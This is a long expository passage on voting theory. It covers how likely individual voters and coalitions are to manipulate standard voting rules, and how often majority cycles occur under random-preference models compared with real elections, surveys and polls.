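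For 1,000 voters and four alternatives, the best guarantee in the neutral case is that a random attempt at manipulation on a random profile succeeds about once in 10²² tries. Searching any given profile takes far fewer tries, since testing all 23 other rankings for every voter takes only 23,000 trials. The guaranteed success rate is so low because the theorem guarantees so few profiles on which any voter can profit by lying.

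Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why computational difficulty might still protect elections from manipulation despite the theorem for neutral rules. Real votes are far from uniformly distributed, the theorem required neutrality, and perhaps only a few voters can manipulate efficiently. Mossel and Rácz removed the need for neutrality. The third reason remains a theoretical possibility, because a success rate of 1/n for a random voter is compatible with one voter who often succeeds and n − 1 who never do.

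Stronger evidence already existed for standard rules. Xia and Conitzer showed in 2008 that, with a fixed number of alternatives, a random lie succeeds with probability at least of order 1/n under STV, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and every rule that awards points by position. For two voters and k alternatives, Dobzinski and Procaccia obtained a lower bound of ε/k⁸ for rules that never elect an alternative if both voters prefer some other one to it. With ε = 0.1 and k = 4, the bound is about 1.5 in a million.

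### One voter in √n

Lower bounds leave open how common manipulable profiles are. Other researchers had been working on upper bounds for many standard rules since the 1970s. Bezalel Peleg proved that under a broad class of rules, including all those that award points by position, the probability that a single voter can manipulate tends to zero as the number of voters n grows. The same holds for a coalition whose size grows more slowly than √n. Arkadii Slinko later showed that for one voter the probability falls at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a constant factor.

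Plurality with three alternatives and 10,000 voters shows where the square root comes from. Under impartial culture, A's lead over B is a sum of 10,000 independent contributions, with a standard deviation of about 82 votes, so each possible lead close to zero has a probability of about 0.49%. With alphabetical tie-breaking, one voter can change the winner only if the top two alternatives are tied or the alphabetically later one is ahead by a single vote. That gives two possible leads for each of the three pairs, and the third alternative trails both about half the time. The total probability is 6 × 0.49% × ½, or about 1.5%. With n voters, it is about 1.47/√n.

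When such a close result does occur, about a sixth of the electorate, or roughly 1,700 voters, ranks the trailing alternative first and the winner last, and each of them could change the winner alone. The third reason for hope therefore fails for plurality, because opportunities to manipulate, though rare, are open to many voters at once. A random voter who submits a random ballot on a random profile gains about once in 1,200 attempts.

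The same calculation for 1,000 voters and four alternatives gives about 6.5%, whereas the best of the general theorems guarantees only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Plurality also shows that a general lower bound has to fall as n grows. Isaksson and colleagues didn't know whether it also has to fall as k grows.

A coalition can overcome a larger gap, because each extra member adds another vote to the challenger. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, proved that for many standard rules under impartial culture, the probability that at most B voters could all gain by misreporting together is of order

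min(B/√n, 1).

This holds for any fixed number of alternatives and a large enough electorate. It covers plurality, Borda and all other rules that give whole-number points for each position, as well as STV, ranked pairs, Schulze, maximin and Copeland, with ties broken in a fixed order. The same formula gives the probability that some group of B voters could change the winner, whether or not they would prefer the new one. The best earlier general results put the probability for a single voter under Borda or STV between order n⁻⁶⁷ and order n⁻¹ᐟ².

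With 10,000 voters, √n is 100, so a single manipulator has an opportunity in on the order of 1% of profiles, and for a coalition of 100 the probability is of order 1. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the formula omits a constant factor that depends on the rule and the number of alternatives. For plurality with three alternatives, the probability is about 1.5% for one manipulator, 14% for ten and 89% for 100. Although 100 people are only 1% of this electorate, they can often change the winner because uniformly random votes usually leave the top two alternatives less than 100 votes apart.

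Xia also proved that the upper bound, of order B/√n, holds for all generalized scoring rules, a family that includes nearly every rule in common use. Some kinds of manipulation are much rarer, such as making the alternative with the lowest score win, which requires a coalition to lift it past all the others at once. Xia found that under rules that award points by position, other than veto, the probability of this is of order (B/√n)ᵏ⁻¹ for coalitions above some minimum size and up to √n. With three alternatives, 10,000 voters and a coalition of ten, B/√n is 0.1, so the probability drops from the order of 10% to the order of 1%.

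Mossel and colleagues asked how likely a coalition of c√n voters is to be able to change the winner, or to elect any alternative it chooses, whether or not its members would want to. For generalized scoring rules, both probabilities rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as c grows. In many computational problems, the hardest cases cluster around a sudden jump, while smooth transitions tend to accompany easy problems. Mossel and colleagues therefore take the smooth rise as a sign, though not a proof, that deciding whether a coalition can succeed is usually easy in practice, even for coalitions of about √n voters.

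They also showed that for large enough c, a coalition of c√n voters can almost always elect any alternative it chooses, under any rule that treats voters alike and gives each alternative a fair chance. The constants are again large. For three equally likely winners and a 90% chance of success, their formula gives a coalition of about 386√n voters, which is more than the whole electorate if there are fewer than about 149,000 voters.

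Because so many rules obey the same B/√n law, it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another, as *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) points out. Removing the limit on coalition size doesn't help either, since the probability that some coalition can manipulate then tends to 1 for many rules under impartial culture, as Kim and Roush showed in 1996. Telling these rules apart requires calculating the missing constants or using other models of voters and real ballots, where rates of coalitional manipulation differ from rule to rule.

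## Beyond uniform, independent voters

Under impartial culture, every pairwise contest has an expected margin of zero, so chance decides the winner, typically by about √n votes among n voters. If each voter instead prefers A to B with probability 51%, A's expected margin is 2% of the electorate. With 100 voters, that is two votes, while chance fluctuations are about ten. With a million voters, it is 20,000 votes and the fluctuations are about 1,000, so A is practically certain to win. The 8.77% rate of majority cycles may therefore not hold under even a tiny departure from impartial culture.

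### A slight shared leaning

Williamson and Sargent studied such a departure in 1967, in a model now called the perturbed culture. Each voter independently adopts a fixed reference ranking, say ABC, with probability θ, and otherwise picks a ranking uniformly at random. The concentration parameter θ measures how strongly the electorate leans towards the reference ranking. A voter ranks A above B with probability

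θ + (1 − θ)/2 = (1 + θ)/2,

so A's expected margin over B is θn votes. The same holds for any two alternatives in the order of the reference ranking.

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, uses the law of large numbers to analyse this model. In a large electorate, the share of voters with each ranking is almost certainly close to its expected value, so any property that holds for the expected shares and all shares close to them almost certainly holds for the actual electorate. For any θ above zero, the expected shares give A a clear majority over every rival, so the probability that no Condorcet winner exists tends to zero as the electorate grows. The argument fails at θ = 0 because every pairwise contest ties in expectation, and small deviations from the expected shares can produce different winners.

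By Hoeffding's inequality, A fails to beat a given rival with probability at most e^(−θ²n/2). With k alternatives, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner is therefore at most (k − 1)e^(−θ²n/2). The table uses the Gaussian approximation to show how quickly majority cycles among three alternatives disappear when θ is only 1%.

| Voters | Expected margin | Typical chance fluctuation | Probability of a majority cycle |
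|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 7.2% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 200 | 1.8% |
| 90,000 | 900 | 300 | 0.13% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | below 10⁻²² |

For a committee of 100, a leaning this weak makes almost no difference. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* describes both impartial culture and the perturbed culture as highly stylised, but finds the perturbed culture's prediction closer to real data. In that model, coalitional manipulation disappears only once θ passes a threshold that depends on the voting rule.

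A small departure from impartial culture can also make cycles almost certain in large electorates. Suppose ABC, BCA and CAB each have probability 17.67%, and the other three rankings 15.67% each. A voter then prefers A to B with probability 51%, and likewise B to C and C to A, so a large enough electorate will almost always have a cycle. List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, calls impartial culture "a rather unstable limiting case" because some distributions arbitrarily close to it almost always produce cycles in large electorates, while others almost never do. List considers the latter more typical, since they have to meet a weaker condition and cycles seem to be rare in practice.

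One can quantify "more typical". If a small departure from equal probabilities is equally likely to go in any direction, it makes a cycle certain with probability 8.77%. This is Guilbaud's number again, because the vote shares in a large random electorate also depart slightly from equality in a random direction.

### The worst case for three alternatives

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that for three alternatives, no other distribution gives a higher rate of cycles in the limit of large electorates, provided its own majority preferences meet one condition. If A at least ties B and B at least ties C, then A must at least tie C. Under this condition, cycles persist in large electorates only if all three pairs tie in expectation, and among distributions with three such ties, impartial culture produces the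 most cycles. Tsetlin and his co-authors conjecture that the same is true for more alternatives.

Without the condition, a single expected tie between two candidates can make cycles common. Suppose half the voters are expected to rank ABC, a quarter BCA and a quarter CAB. A is then expected to beat B by three to one, and B to beat C by the same margin, while C and A are equally likely to beat each other. In a large electorate, a win for C over A almost always creates a cycle, so cycles occur about half the time.

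The theorem also describes only the limit as the number of voters grows. If the probability of ABC rises to 50.2% and the other two fall to 24.9% each, the probability of a cycle tends to zero as the electorate grows, but it is still about 34% with 10,000 voters. With a million voters, it is about 0.003%.

In earlier simulations with 1,000,001 voters and three alternatives, allowing voters to be indifferent between alternatives lowered the rate of cycles from 8.8% to 5.6%. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had become more realistic. Tsetlin and colleagues object that almost any change to impartial culture, realistic or not, lowers the rate. A model that predicts few cycles therefore does not necessarily describe voters well.

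### Arrow's theorem when some rankings are more likely

Mossel's 2009 theorem assumed that all rankings are equally likely. Mossel, Oleszkiewicz and Sen (2011), in *On Reverse Hypercontractivity*, extended it to voters who draw their rankings independently from any single distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability. As before, an IIA rule that produces paradoxes rarely enough must be close to a paradox-free rule, but the threshold for "rarely enough" now also depends on the distribution.

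The extension required a new version of Borell's inequality, because the original covered only votes that split evenly on average. The new version holds in the same form for every finite distribution. Mossel had conjectured that the inequality would weaken for distributions with very rare outcomes, as related inequalities do.

The theorem therefore applies to the perturbed culture, even though majority cycles vanish there. This is consistent with the theorem because majority rule is close to a paradox-free rule under this culture. With θ = 1% and a million voters, it returns the reference ranking ABC practically every time, so it barely differs from a rule that ignores the votes and always returns ABC. Under impartial culture, by contrast, majority rule is far from every paradox-free rule.

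The theorem still rules out low paradox rates for rules whose results stay uncertain. Suppose θ is 1%, and an alternative earlier in the reference ranking must lead by more than 1% of the electorate to beat a later one. Every contest is then close to a coin toss again, and in a large electorate the rule produces a cycle about 8.8% of the time. But few groups would want a rule that cancels out their members' shared leaning. Arrow's theorem is therefore only a small problem for majority rule when voters are independent and lean towards one ranking.

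The condition that every ranking has a positive probability matters too. Single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings, and majority rule can then avoid cycles even when no pair's result is predictable. Mossel and colleagues consider their distributions more realistic than the uniform one, but add that assuming independent voters remains a problem.

### Voters who pull one another towards agreement

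Koehler and Mossel drop independence. Their model, which the physicists Raffaelli and Marsili had studied before them, uses the Kendall tau distance d(i, j), the number of pairs of alternatives that voters i and j rank in opposite orders. The probability of a profile is proportional to

exp(−(β/n) Σ d(i, j)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of voters. At β = 0 this is impartial culture, and as β rises, profiles with less disagreement become more likely. The model doesn't favour any alternative, because each voter taken alone is still equally likely to hold any ranking.

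One can simulate the model by repeatedly choosing a voter at random and redrawing that voter's ranking with a bias towards the other voters' rankings. If all the other voters shared the same ranking, the chosen voter would adopt it with probability 64% at β = 3/4, compared with 17% at β = 0.

For three alternatives and β below 3/4, the probability of a Condorcet winner in a large electorate is

(3/2π) arccos(3/(4β − 9)).

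This gives Guilbaud's 91.2% at β = 0, 96.1% at β = 0.5, and values approaching 100% as β approaches 3/4. Above 3/4, the probability of a majority cycle falls exponentially with the number of voters. Koehler and Mossel did not analyse β = 3/4.

The formula comes from the same Gaussian calculation as before. Let X, Y and Z be the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A. The total disagreement depends only on these margins, and the model multiplies the probability of each profile by a factor proportional to

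exp(β(X² + Y² + Z²)/2n).

After this reweighting the margins are still approximately Gaussian, but the correlation between any two of them changes from −1/3 to −3/(9 − 4β).

As β approaches 3/4, the variance of each margin grows without limit relative to n. The variance of X + Y + Z rises only from n to 4n/3, because each voter's ranking is consistent and so contributes +1 or −1 to the sum. Three large margins with the same sign would make the sum far larger than this variance allows, so cycles disappear. The electorate becomes more decisive even though no alternative is favored in advance.

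Koehler and Mossel also proved a quantitative Arrow theorem for every β below 3/4. It has the same form as the 2009 theorem, with a δ that depends on ε and β but not on n. They could carry over Mossel's result because, in this range, an event's probability tends to zero in their model exactly when it does under impartial culture.

Above 3/4 the theorem fails because majority rule almost never cycles, even though it is far from every paradox-free rule. It is far from them because, by symmetry, each alternative still wins each contest half the time, and any one voter disagrees with the majority on a fixed share of profiles. This is a more genuine escape from Arrow's theorem than the perturbed culture offers, since nobody could have predicted the group's ranking before the voters began to influence one another.

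For k alternatives, Koehler and Mossel proved the theorem for β below 1/(k − 1) and showed that the behaviour changes once β exceeds 3/(k + 1). They conjecture that the change happens exactly at 3/(k + 1).

### Agreement within small groups

In a second model, Koehler and Mossel divide the voters into pairs, and each voter is influenced only by their partner. With three alternatives, the probability of a Condorcet winner rises from 91.2% to a peak of about 92.9% near β = 0.5, then falls back towards 91.2%. When the influence is very strong, partners always agree, so the electorate behaves like one half the size whose voters choose independently.

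A quantitative Arrow theorem holds in this model for every β. Koehler and Mossel think that as the pull grows, cycles probably also become rarer and then more common again in electorates with a few close-knit communities that have little contact with each other. More agreement inside each community could then make cycles more common, so whether discussion reduces cycles depends on who talks to whom.

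### An adversary with imperfect control

All these models assume a particular distribution of preferences. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, instead looks for guarantees that hold for a whole set of distributions. The approach adapts smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng developed to explain why an algorithm that is slow on some contrived inputs usually runs fast. An adversary trying to cause a failure assigns each voter a distribution from a permitted set, and the voters then draw their rankings independently. This allows any correlation between voters' underlying preferences, but none between the random noise in their votes.

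Xia assumes that the set of permitted distributions is closed and that every distribution in it gives each ranking at least some fixed positive probability. Then, for any fixed number of alternatives, either the probability of a majority cycle falls exponentially with the number of voters, whatever the adversary does, or the adversary can keep that probability above some positive constant for infinitely many sizes of electorate.

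Majority cycles become vanishingly rare as the electorate grows if no permitted distribution, or mixture of permitted distributions, has a weak majority cycle, in which each alternative beats or ties the next. If even one has such a cycle, majority cycles may persist. The condition includes mixtures because the adversary can assign different distributions to different parts of the electorate. It includes ties because chance can turn them into wins in either direction, as in the toss-up between A and C above.

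With three alternatives, cycles vanish if every permitted distribution gives both A and B an expected majority over C, because C then cannot be part of a cycle. They also vanish in the perturbed culture if the adversary can choose each voter's θ above some minimum but must give everyone the same reference ranking. If the adversary can also choose the reference rankings, assigning each of ABC, BCA and CAB to a third of the voters makes a cycle almost certain in a large electorate. More generally, cycles can't vanish if the permitted set is symmetric among the alternatives, since some mixture then makes every contest a tie.

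Xia treats the favourable case as a way around Arrow's theorem, because majority rule then satisfies all of the theorem's conditions with probability close to one. Whether a real electorate fits that case depends on how far its voters lean in the same direction, which is an empirical question.

### Why noise removes some failures and not others

In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) use a slightly narrower model, in which the adversary chooses a full profile and independent noise then alters each ranking. They ask whether a failure becomes unlikely in large electorates for every starting profile and every fixed positive level of noise. The answer depends on the shape of the set of profiles where the failure occurs.

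Under most voting rules, the winner changes only where a few scores or margins tie, so a small group can change the winner only if the profile is within a few votes of such a tie. Noise spreads the tally over a range of order √n votes, so the profile is unlikely to be that close. Flanigan et al. prove that, for essentially every standard rule, the probability that a group can successfully manipulate the result tends to zero if the group's size grows more slowly than √n.

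A voting rule can violate IIA even when the vote isn't close. Suppose 40% of voters rank A, B, C; 35% rank B, C, A; and 25% rank C, B, A. Under plurality A wins, but if the last group moves C below B, B wins with 60%, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B. The same violation is still possible if noise changes each group's share by one percentage point. Flanigan and colleagues find that, for every rule they examine, some IIA violations survive small noise with probability approaching one. Majority cycles with wide margins persist for the same reason.

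Flanigan and colleagues nevertheless show that noise resolves a version of Arrow's theorem for rules that pick a winner. Their example is a rule that elects voter 1's favourite on every profile except one. The exception means that the rule isn't a dictatorship by Arrow's definition, but noise makes profiles where it matters very unlikely, so the rule almost always satisfies IIA and unanimity. They acknowledge that this way around the theorem is trivial. The quantitative theorems exclude such rules by requiring a rule to be ε-far from every dictatorship.

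To close the loophole, they suggest a condition called local non-dictatorship, which requires that, on a given profile, no voter can make any alternative win just by ranking it first while everyone else's ballot stays the same. The almost-dictatorship fails this condition on nearly every profile. Whether some other rule can satisfy the stronger condition together with IIA and unanimity, with high probability after noise, remains open.

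*Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia, 2021) also establishes a limit to how rare manipulation can become. It considers permitted sets that meet the conditions above and include impartial culture, at least as a mixture. For any voting rule and any group size B up to √n, the adversary can ensure that, with probability at least of order B/√n, either the rule fails to elect an existing Condorcet winner or a group of at most B voters can manipulate it. If the rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, this is a lower bound on the probability of manipulation that the adversary can ensure.

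For one voter this lower bound is of order 1/√n, much larger than the n⁻⁶⁷ in the general theorem for impartial culture. Several familiar rules, including Copeland and ranked pairs, achieve the best possible order. The bound does not apply to a perturbed culture with a fixed reference ranking and θ above some minimum, because no mixture then makes every contest a tie. Under plurality in such a culture, the expected leader is ahead by a fixed share of the votes, so a single voter's chance of changing the winner falls exponentially with n.

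### Realistic noise can need enormous electorates

The general guarantees about noise weaken as p, the smallest probability that noise turns one given ranking into another, gets smaller. The error is proportional to 1/(p^(3/2) √n), so reducing p by a factor of ten requires a thousand times as many voters for the same guarantee. Realistic noise should make p small, since a passing mood may swap two alternatives that a voter likes about equally but will hardly ever reverse the voter's whole ranking.

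The Mallows model describes noise of this kind. The probability that a voter ends up with a given ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where d is its Kendall tau distance from the voter's original ranking. At φ = 0 nothing changes, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. With six alternatives and φ = 0.1, about 60% of voters keep their original ranking, while a complete reversal has probability about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Up to constants, the general bound is then trivial unless there are more than 10⁴⁵ voters.

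Flanigan and colleagues obtain better bounds by analysing each voting rule separately, and the bounds differ greatly between rules. Manipulation by a single voter becomes rare under plurality once the electorate is much larger than k⁵/φ, but under the veto rule this requires an electorate at least of order 1/φᵏ⁻². With 20 alternatives and φ = 0.1, these expressions are about 3 × 10⁷ and 10¹⁸.

The veto rule does badly because most small changes to a ballot don't affect the scores. Suppose all voters originally rank A and B in the top two places and spread their last places over the other alternatives. A and B then tie for the win because neither has any last places, and noise breaks the tie only if it moves one of them to the bottom of some ballot. With ten alternatives, φ = 0.1 and a million voters, the tie survives at least 99% of the time. A voter who prefers A to B can then make A the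 sole winner by putting B last. Under plurality, swapping the top two alternatives on a ballot changes the scores, so the same noise breaks ties much more easily.

These numbers apply when the starting profile is unfavourable and only noise can change it. If all voters start from the same ranking, weaker noise makes cycles rarer. With φ = 0.1, each voter then keeps any two neighbouring alternatives in their original order with probability 91%, so even a small committee will rarely produce a cycle.

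## Majority cycles in real ballots and surveys

In 2014, Adrian Van Deemen surveyed the evidence on whether real voters agree enough to avoid majority cycles and concluded that the question was far from settled. He found only 47 empirical studies from 1955 to 2010, covering 265 elections, according to Song's *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (2021).

Suitable data were scarce because most elections use plurality ballots, which record only first choices and so give little information about head-to-head contests. In the Dutch election of 2017, for example, the centre-left D66 came fourth with 12% of the vote, yet survey ratings suggest it would have beaten every other party head to head. Most of the early studies covered only a few elections each, often in universities or professional associations, and few estimated sampling error. Researchers may also have picked some elections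 because they suspected a cycle, in which case the share of cycles among the 265 would overstate how common cycles are.

### 253 national elections

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, avoided this problem by using a single source for 59 countries, the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems. After a national election, its survey teams ask people to rate how much they like up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The data cover 253 elections between 1996 and 2021, with about 1,700 respondents per election. Barbaro and Kurella turned each respondent's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference and placing unrated parties below all rated ones. Party A beats party B if more respondents prefer A to B than B to A.

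None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011.

Barbaro and Kurella used the bootstrap to test how much these results depended on who happened to be in the sample. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples of the same size from the original respondents with replacement, so a sample could include some respondents several times and others not at all. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples produced a cycle, and in nearly all the others fewer than 1% did. The main exceptions were the Peruvian parliamentary election of 2011, with cycles in 18% of samples, and the Icelandic election of 2003, with 11%. The rate was below 4% in every presidential election except Peru's.

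Even for the Peruvian presidential election, 74% of the samples gave a consistent ranking. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for groups of voters that the survey had under-represented, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. Weighting had the opposite effect for Croatia in 2007, where cycles appeared in 11.4% of samples after weighting. Weights exist for only some of the elections, so a few other results might also change if weights were available for all of them.

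Ratings are imprecise too, and someone who gives two parties a 6 may still slightly prefer one of them. Barbaro and Kurella therefore added a random amount of up to 1.1 points in either direction to every rating, again 10,000 times per election. This broke all the ties and reversed some close preferences. Only four elections had cycles in more than 5% of runs, and in Iceland the rate fell to 2%.

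An election with a Condorcet winner can still have a majority cycle among the other parties or candidates, so they also checked every set of three within each election. Five of these 8,099 triples (0.06%) were cyclic. If voters in a large electorate had ranked at random, about 710 would have been.

Close results don't necessarily make a cycle likely. Among 938 Dutch respondents in 2017, 342 preferred D66 to the conservative VVD and 327 preferred the VVD, while 376 preferred the VVD to the green party GroenLinks and 368 preferred GroenLinks. If both results flipped, GroenLinks would beat the VVD, the VVD would beat D66, and D66 would still beat GroenLinks. But a few more VVD supporters in the sample would help the VVD in both contests, making the first flip more likely and the second less likely. Only people who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last would push both results towards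 a cycle, and about 50 respondents had that ranking.

### Ranked ballots and online polls

Ranked ballots record voters' rankings directly, so researchers don't have to infer them from ratings. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, analysed four collections of such ballots while testing a new voting rule. The American collection consists of ballots from 510 public elections and 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association.

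| Collection | Elections | Average number of candidates | Average number of voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9* | 33* | 5,884 (26.4%) |

*Averages for the polls that had a Condorcet winner.

In both American exceptions, a few voters could have broken the cycle. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, with about 10,000 voters, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had swapped the two, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In an Oakland school board election in 2022, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo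 beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner if 24 of the voters who preferred Manigo to him had swapped the two.

One of the Scottish cycles, in the West Garioch ward of Aberdeenshire in 2022, was closer still. About 4,200 people voted, and the three head-to-head margins were 9, 14 and 70 votes. The cycle did not affect who won, because the ward had three seats and all three candidates in the cycle were elected.

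### Why so many online polls have no winner

The online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found in 2024 that 83% of its nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, as did 98.8% of those with at least 300 votes. The larger polls had a Condorcet winner about as often as Scottish council elections, so the online polls' high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that people have more coherent preferences about politicians than about other things.

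Cycles are also rare in film ratings. In a study that Song describes, Nicholas Mattei used the ratings of 480,189 Netflix users to build three-film elections, each with more than 350 voters. In three separate samples of 2,000 films, between 0.04% and 0.06% of these elections had a cycle. All 28 of the psychologists' elections had a Condorcet winner.

The number of voters is a better explanation. Real voters usually lean towards some options, and chance can outweigh a slight leaning much more easily in a small poll than in a large one. Under impartial culture, however, which assumes no such leaning, small electorates have slightly fewer cycles than large ones.

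Having many options also makes failure more likely. If a large electorate ranked eight options at random, there would be no winner 41.5% of the time, so a failure rate of 26.4% probably still reflects some agreement among the voters. The available figures don't separate the effect of few voters from the effect of many options.

Some of the failures come from ties, which are common in small groups, rather than cycles. Todd and Volić do not report how many of the 5,884 polls without a winner had a cycle, so 26.4% is an upper limit on the share of polls in which every option loses to another.

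### Races, charts and city rankings

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) provides evidence on how much ties matter. Its dataset contains 7,582 sets of rankings gathered from sports, music charts, surveys and statistical indicators. Most of the "voters" in these data are not people. In a Tour de France, for instance, each stage counts as a voter, and its ranking is the order of the riders' times. In a month of Spotify charts, each day counts as a voter, and its ranking is that day's chart.

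Boehmer and Schaar took 12 types of data and drew 500 small elections from each, with 15 alternatives and 30 votes per election. They didn't count cycles in the original 7,582 sets, which differ greatly in size. Of the 6,000 small elections, 86% had a Condorcet winner. In another 8%, some alternative lost to no other but tied with at least one. In the remaining 6% or so, every alternative lost to another, so ties accounted for more than half of the elections without a Condorcet winner.

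Condorcet winners were more common when the votes were more similar. In data where votes differ little, such as daily music charts from the same month, about 96% of elections had a Condorcet winner. The lowest rate, 37%, was for cities ranked by 12 measures of quality of life. This is close to the 39% expected when a large electorate ranks 15 alternatives at random. The measures have less in common than voters with a shared leaning do, and a city that does well on one may do badly on another.

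### Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016

Barbaro and Kurella identify two probable cycles in earlier research on national elections. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard studied one, in the Danish election of 1994, and Richard Potthoff and Michael Munger studied the other, in the US presidential election of 2016. Barbaro and Kurella can't confirm or refute either with their own data, because the surveys they used began in 1996 and they excluded US elections in which respondents had rated only two candidates. Even if both cycles are genuine, they are rare exceptions.

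A second possible American cycle concerns the Republican nomination for the same presidential election. Song reports that three of four potential candidates (Jeb Bush, Chris Christie, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker) formed a cycle in a Monmouth University poll from early 2015. The poll took place long before the primaries, and these comparisons did not include Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, so we can learn little from them about the choice that Republican voters finally faced.

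### When indifferent voters count against the winner

Another study that used the same series of surveys seems to contradict Barbaro and Kurella. Kalandrakis and Desai (2025), in *The Core of the Party System*, tested 1,176 parties in 196 election surveys and found a Condorcet winner in only 13.8% of the surveys. The figure rose to only 42.3% when they counted every survey in which they couldn't statistically rule one out.

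The difference lies mainly in how they treat indifference. In a 2022 draft of the paper, Desai and Kalandrakis define a Condorcet winner as a party that more than half of all respondents strictly prefer to each rival. Respondents who like two parties equally therefore count against both. In the Dutch survey, D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327, but 269 of the 938 respondents expressed no preference between them. D66 wins that contest by Barbaro and Kurella's definition, but only 36% of the sample preferred it to the VVD, well short of the majority that Desai and Kalandrakis require.

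Indifference is common in such surveys, partly because respondents who dislike several parties may give them all the same low rating. Desai and Kalandrakis acknowledge that some respondents who report indifference may have a preference, which makes their test more likely to reject a true Condorcet winner.

The lack of a winner in their sense does not imply a cycle. They also looked for parties that no rival defeats, where a defeat again requires more than half of all respondents to prefer the rival. In all 196 surveys, the data were consistent with at least one such party. No such party would exist if every party were defeated in a cycle, so these results give no sign of such cycles either. Barbaro and Kurella's definition is the relevant one for comparison with Guilbaud's 8.77%, because under it A defeats B whenever more voters prefer A to B than the reverse.

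### Incomplete ballots and missing candidates

Real ballots are often incomplete. Scottish voters do not have to rank every candidate, as Graham-Squire and McCune note in *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023). *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that most of the flaws it looked for were rare, but that winners often lacked a majority of all ballots because some voters had ranked none of the candidates left in the final round.

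A ballot that leaves out two candidates has no effect on the contest between them. In Oakland, people who ranked only Resnick had no say in whether Manigo beat Hutchinson, a contest decided by 46 votes. If a few more voters had ranked every candidate, that cycle could have disappeared. In another close election, complete ballots might have revealed one. Surveys have the same problem when respondents don't rate every party. Barbaro and Kurella tested its effect by giving unrated parties the median rating from other respondents instead of placing them last. This changed the Condorcet winner in some elections but barely changed the number of cycles.

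Different counts of the same ballots can also produce different totals. Todd and Volić calculate that Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, whereas election officials announced a margin of 256 in the final round, between the same two candidates. The 43-vote discrepancy may come from how irregular ballots were treated, and it is nearly as large as the 46-vote margin on which the cycle depends.

Who stands for election also matters. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* points out that parties often put up more than one candidate in Scotland, where most council elections fill several seats. A party's supporters may rank its candidates in different orders, which can produce close contests between them. This may be one reason why Scotland has more elections without a Condorcet winner than the United States or Australia. Its smaller electorates may be another. Contests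 within a party don't explain the West Garioch cycle, where no two candidates came from the same party.

Ballots and surveys cover only the options on offer. Desai and Kalandrakis give an example with five voters and four parties. Each voter has a position on two issues and prefers parties closer to it. One party beats the other three, but a new party with a different combination of policies could beat it. With several issues, there is almost always some policy package that would defeat the current winner. The low rates of cycles therefore apply to choices among a handful of established parties or candidates. Cycles may be much more common in a legislature that can keep amending a bill.

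### Why real cycles are so much rarer than 8.77%

The 8.77% is best compared with observed rates for triples, because the chance that an election has no Condorcet winner also depends on the number of candidates. Song provides the largest count for politicians, using 1,022 sets of German survey responses from 1977 to 2019. Respondents rated between four and 21 politicians from −5 to 5. Of the 181,579 triples, 206 (0.11%) were cyclic, including some cycles with a tie. The rate was 0.06% for parties and candidates in 59 countries and 0.04% to 0.06% for films, so the observed rates are 80 to 200 times lower than impartial culture predicts.

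One reason is that some politicians are more popular than others. Song compared 41,512 pairs of politicians with different median ratings. The politician with the higher median won head-to-head in all but 213 pairs (99.5%), and in those 213 the medians differed by at most one point. If head-to-head results always followed the medians, there could be no cycles, because A's median can't be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. About a quarter of all pairs had equal medians, which leaves some room for cycles among politicians of similar popularity.

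Political opinion also tends to follow a left–right order. If preferences over a left, a centre and a right party are single-peaked, nobody ranks the centre party last. The left party can then beat the centre party only if more than half of the voters rank the left party first, in which case it also beats the right party. Likewise, if the right party beats the centre party, it also beats the left party, so a cycle is impossible. Real voters come close to this pattern but don't follow it exactly. In the Dutch survey of 2017, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked D66 last among the three parties. Barbaro and Kurella found that centrist parties in their surveys were much less likely to be ranked last than the parties to their left and right.

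They also found that respondents give lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale. This distance alone accounts for about half of the variation in ratings, and their model accounts for 83% once it also allows for differences between respondents and between elections. They needed three dimensions to describe how people rated the parties in about half of the elections, and two dimensions in another third.

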